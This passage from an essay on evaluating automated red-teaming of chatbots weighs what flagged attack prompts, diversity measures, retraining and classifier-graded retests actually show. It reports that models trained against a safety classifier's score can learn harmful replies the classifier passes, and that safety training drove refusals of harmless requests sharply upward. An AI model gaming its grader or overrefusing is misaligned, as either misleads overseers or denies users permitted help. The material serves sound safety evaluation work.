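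A classifier's false positives would hide very small elicitation probabilities. If it wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000 regardless of the query, every query appears to have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, even when the true value is one in a million. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by computing the probability of a fixed piece of text. In the test with sampled replies, they searched for a keyword, so a refusal that named the ingredient would have counted as a success.

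### "Most of its failure modes have been found"

Claiming that a set of failures covers every kind of failure requires a rule for deciding when two failures are the same. The search must also be able to reach every kind, and the classifier must be able to detect each one.

The usual measures of variety compare the prompts' wording, as Self-BLEU does, or their meaning. To compare meaning, a program converts each prompt to a list of numbers and takes the average distance between the lists. Yun and colleagues found that prompts could be far apart in meaning by this measure and still concentrate on one kind of harm. Several of their example prompts from an ordinary GFlowNet are differently worded questions about how to find out where somebody lives.

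They proposed a "categorical distance", which uses the hazard category that Llama Guard 2 assigns to each prompt. Two prompts are at distance 1 if their categories differ and 0 if they match. If $f_k$ is the share of prompts in category $k$, the average distance is

$$1 - \sum_k f_k^2,$$

the probability that two randomly chosen prompts belong to different categories. It is 0 if all the prompts are in one category and 0.83 if they are spread evenly over six. In the published examples, the method by Yun and colleagues reached six of Llama Guard 2's 11 categories, while each of the older methods stayed in one.

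However, an attacker can reach a new category with a false positive. One of the printed prompts, in the category for specialised advice, asks about the treatment for tetanus, and the chatbot recommends the antitoxin that doctors use. Another asks for a US senator's phone number, and the chatbot refers the user to the senator's official website. Some policies might forbid these answers, but most readers wouldn't call them failures. Categorical distance also misses any harm for which the classifier has no category.

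### A thousand inputs and five faults

Suppose a search returns 1,000 flagged prompts, all worded differently. Reviewers read the replies and sort them.

| What the reviewers find | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Refusals that mention a weapon (false positives) | 300 |
| Garbled text (false positives) | 100 |
| The chatbot reveals a private person's address | 420 |
| It gives dangerous instructions as part of a story | 130 |
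| It ignores its rules in one particular language | 35 |
| It returns a user's insults | 14 |
| It encourages a user's delusion | 1 |

The 1,000 inputs are evidence of only five faults, and 70% of the 600 real failures are about addresses, so the effective number of faults is just 1.8. This number is one divided by the sum of the squares of each fault's share of the real failures. The single prompt about a delusion hardly affects it, but may be the most important failure the search found.

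The reviewers grouped these failures by reading them, and they could be wrong about which ones share a cause. A more practical test is to repair one group and see whether the others disappear. Yun and colleagues came close to this when they trained a target model on one method's prompts and attacked it with another's. The table shows how often copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, resisted each attack after training on 1,024 prompts from a single method.

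| Copy trained to refuse prompts from | Attacked with REINFORCE | Attacked with novelty reward | Attacked with GFlowNet | Attacked with Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack method | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| REINFORCE | 100% | 100% | 60.7% | 27.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 100% | 100% | 70.0% | 27.8% |
| GFlowNet | 100% | 100% | 97.7% | 68.7% |
| Active Attacks | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.1% |

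Training the target on REINFORCE's prompts also stopped every attack from the method with a novelty reward, and training it on that method's prompts stopped every REINFORCE attack. By this test, about 2,000 prompts had exposed only one weakness, or a few closely related ones, even though one attacker got extra reward for variety. However, if the target learns to refuse more of everything, unrelated weaknesses will look like the same one.

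A red team can also estimate the chance that the next real failure will reveal a new fault. The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use for undiscovered species, divides the number of faults seen exactly once by the number of real failures observed. In the example, the result is about one in 600. Like the $3/n$ bound, this estimate requires independent prompts from a fixed distribution and doesn't cover faults that the classifier never flags.

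### "It is safer after training on these cases"

Training a copy of Mistral on REINFORCE's prompts raised the share of them it resisted from 0.6% to 100%. A developer who retested it only with REINFORCE would think the problem was solved, but prompts from Active Attacks still succeeded 72% of the time. To support a claim of improved safety, developers need to retest with prompts from a search that was not used in training.

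A safety evaluation also needs harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything passes every attack test. Yun and colleagues found no general loss on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests contain few requests that a cautious model might refuse by mistake. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, with the score from Jev, a commercial safety classifier, as the reward. In one run, the success rate of HarmBench's harmful requests fell from 24.0% to 4.7%, but the model's refusal rate on harmless requests that merely look dangerous rose from 17.9% to 76.9%.

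Finally, if the classifier that supplied the training signal also judges the replies in the retest, a better score may mean only that the model has learned to produce replies that this classifier rates as safe.

### One classifier in every role

Yun and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 to reward the attackers, choose which prompts to keep, assign the categories and grade the trained targets. A resistance rate of 99% therefore means that Llama Guard 2 scored 99% of the replies below 0.5. The researchers had trained the targets to write refusals, so real improvement is the most likely explanation. A high resistance rate is more doubtful when the target is trained against the classifier's score, because the target can then learn to write harmful replies that the classifier scores as safe.

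If a product filter blocks every reply that scores at least $t$, and the grader applies the same classifier and threshold to the remaining replies, the measured failure rate is zero for any model.

The obvious way to check a classifier's scores is to have people or other judges regrade the model's outputs. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues used Perspective to filter the training data and grade the results, but they filtered the model's outputs with a separate classifier so that Perspective wouldn't both filter and grade them. Under the strongest combinations of filters, the share of harmless prompts that got at least one toxic-scoring continuation in 25 tries fell from 44% to 1%. At least three people then rated each of 300 samples per model. Their toxicity ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the models really had become less toxic.

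After strong filtering, most of the outputs that Perspective still scored above 0.75 were false positives, because training had removed much of the text that was toxic by both Perspective's scores and human judgment. Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering the score further would make the text any less toxic. It might instead worsen existing side effects, since the filtered models had already become worse at predicting text about marginalised groups.

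Lee, Moon and colleagues looked for the opposite kind of mistake, harmful replies that Jev passes with at least 93% confidence. As they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they had two other judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, grade the replies without affecting the reward. They tracked both the number of harmful replies in this blind spot and their share of all remaining harmful replies. These can move in opposite directions. If harmful replies fall from 10% to 1% of all replies, and those in the blind spot fall from 1% to 0.5%, the number in the blind spot has halved but their share has risen from a tenth to a half.

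This is roughly what happened. Measured with Qwen3Guard, the amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's raw score as the reward, including a drop from 1.48% to 0.54% of replies to harmful prompts in the main Llama run. The share rose in most comparisons. The models had become safer, but Jev had become less reliable at judging the harm that remained.

The result changed when the researchers turned Jev's score into a yes-or-no reward with a cutoff at 0.5. Harm in the blind spot rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs. The success rate on HarmBench still fell, from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have seen an improvement.

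These figures depend on Qwen3Guard, which also makes mistakes. Two people labelled 200 replies from two of the runs that used the raw score. Of the replies that Qwen3Guard had flagged and Jev had confidently passed, only 13.3% were harmful according to the final human labels. The two people often disagreed (kappa was 0.21). Nobody labelled replies from the yes-or-no runs, so the size of the increase in those runs is uncertain.

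### When the second judge agrees

*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a way to train a model to resist attacks that unfold over several messages. The researchers regraded the results with five judges that had no part in the training. The version with a "self-verified reward" came first or second in all 25 combinations of judge and test set. A version with an external reward fell outside the top two in nine of them, and which of two competing methods ranked higher depended on the judge. The researchers interpret the first version's consistently high ranking as a sign of safer behaviour.

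That is good evidence against a quirk of one judge, but weaker evidence against mistakes that judges share. Before training, Lee, Moon and colleagues found 30 harmful replies that Jev confidently passed. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of them, when about three would be expected if the two judges' errors were independent. In the later sample, people labelled ten of Jev's confident passes as harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both much more capable models, each caught only one of the ten.

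People can find errors that several judges share if they also read replies the judges called safe. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini both cleaned the training data and graded the trained models. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies it had called unsafe and 100 it had called safe, without seeing its verdicts. It agreed with them on 93% of the replies, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements it had called a reply safe that they labelled unsafe.

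That is 13% of its "safe" verdicts. If the same share held for a trained model with a reported failure rate of 2%, the true rate would be nearly 15%. The share is probably lower for a model that seldom fails, but measuring how much lower would require labels on that model's replies. The same blind spot may have affected the training data, since GPT-4o-mini could remove only the harmful examples it detected.

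### Reassurance or discovery

Feffer and colleagues doubt that published red teaming justifies the reliance that companies and governments place on it. The six exercises they examined, on systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, all revealed problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three gave specific examples of what the testers found, and it was often hard to tell whether the developer had dealt with the risks. Crowdworkers, who had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, tended to return to risks where harmful output was easy to get, so they may have left harder ones untested. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a show of protection that mainly reassures people.

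The lack of cancelled releases is weaker evidence than it seems, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases through public reports and news stories, and a company that shelved a model would have less reason to publish a report on it. A developer can also fix a problem and then release the model. Still, Feffer and colleagues give a reason to expect few cancellations. A company's own testers have a conflict of interest when deciding whether to recommend blocking a release, and outside testers usually have no power to block one.

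Bullwinkel and colleagues answer some of this scepticism by arguing that red teaming is valuable for discovering harms that no benchmark covers yet, and that it was never meant to measure safety. For example, Microsoft's team talked to chatbots in the role of people who were grieving or thinking of hurting themselves. They then worked with psychologists, sociologists and medical experts on guidelines for telling an acceptable reply from a risky one. This gave them the beginnings of a criterion for risky replies, which is needed before anyone can measure how often such replies occur. The team expects to repeat the work indefinitely, in cycles of attack and repair that make each new attack harder.

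The two sides mostly agree that red teaming can uncover failures. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object to what others infer from these findings. When a company tells a regulator that it has red-teamed a model, it encourages the conclusion that failures are rare or that testers have found most of them. A list of discovered failures doesn't support either conclusion.

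Microsoft's reply doesn't fully answer the complaint about follow-up. Finding a failure protects nobody until the developer acts on it. Outsiders can check whether it has acted only if it publishes what it changed, which inputs it used in the retest, and who or what judged the model's outputs.
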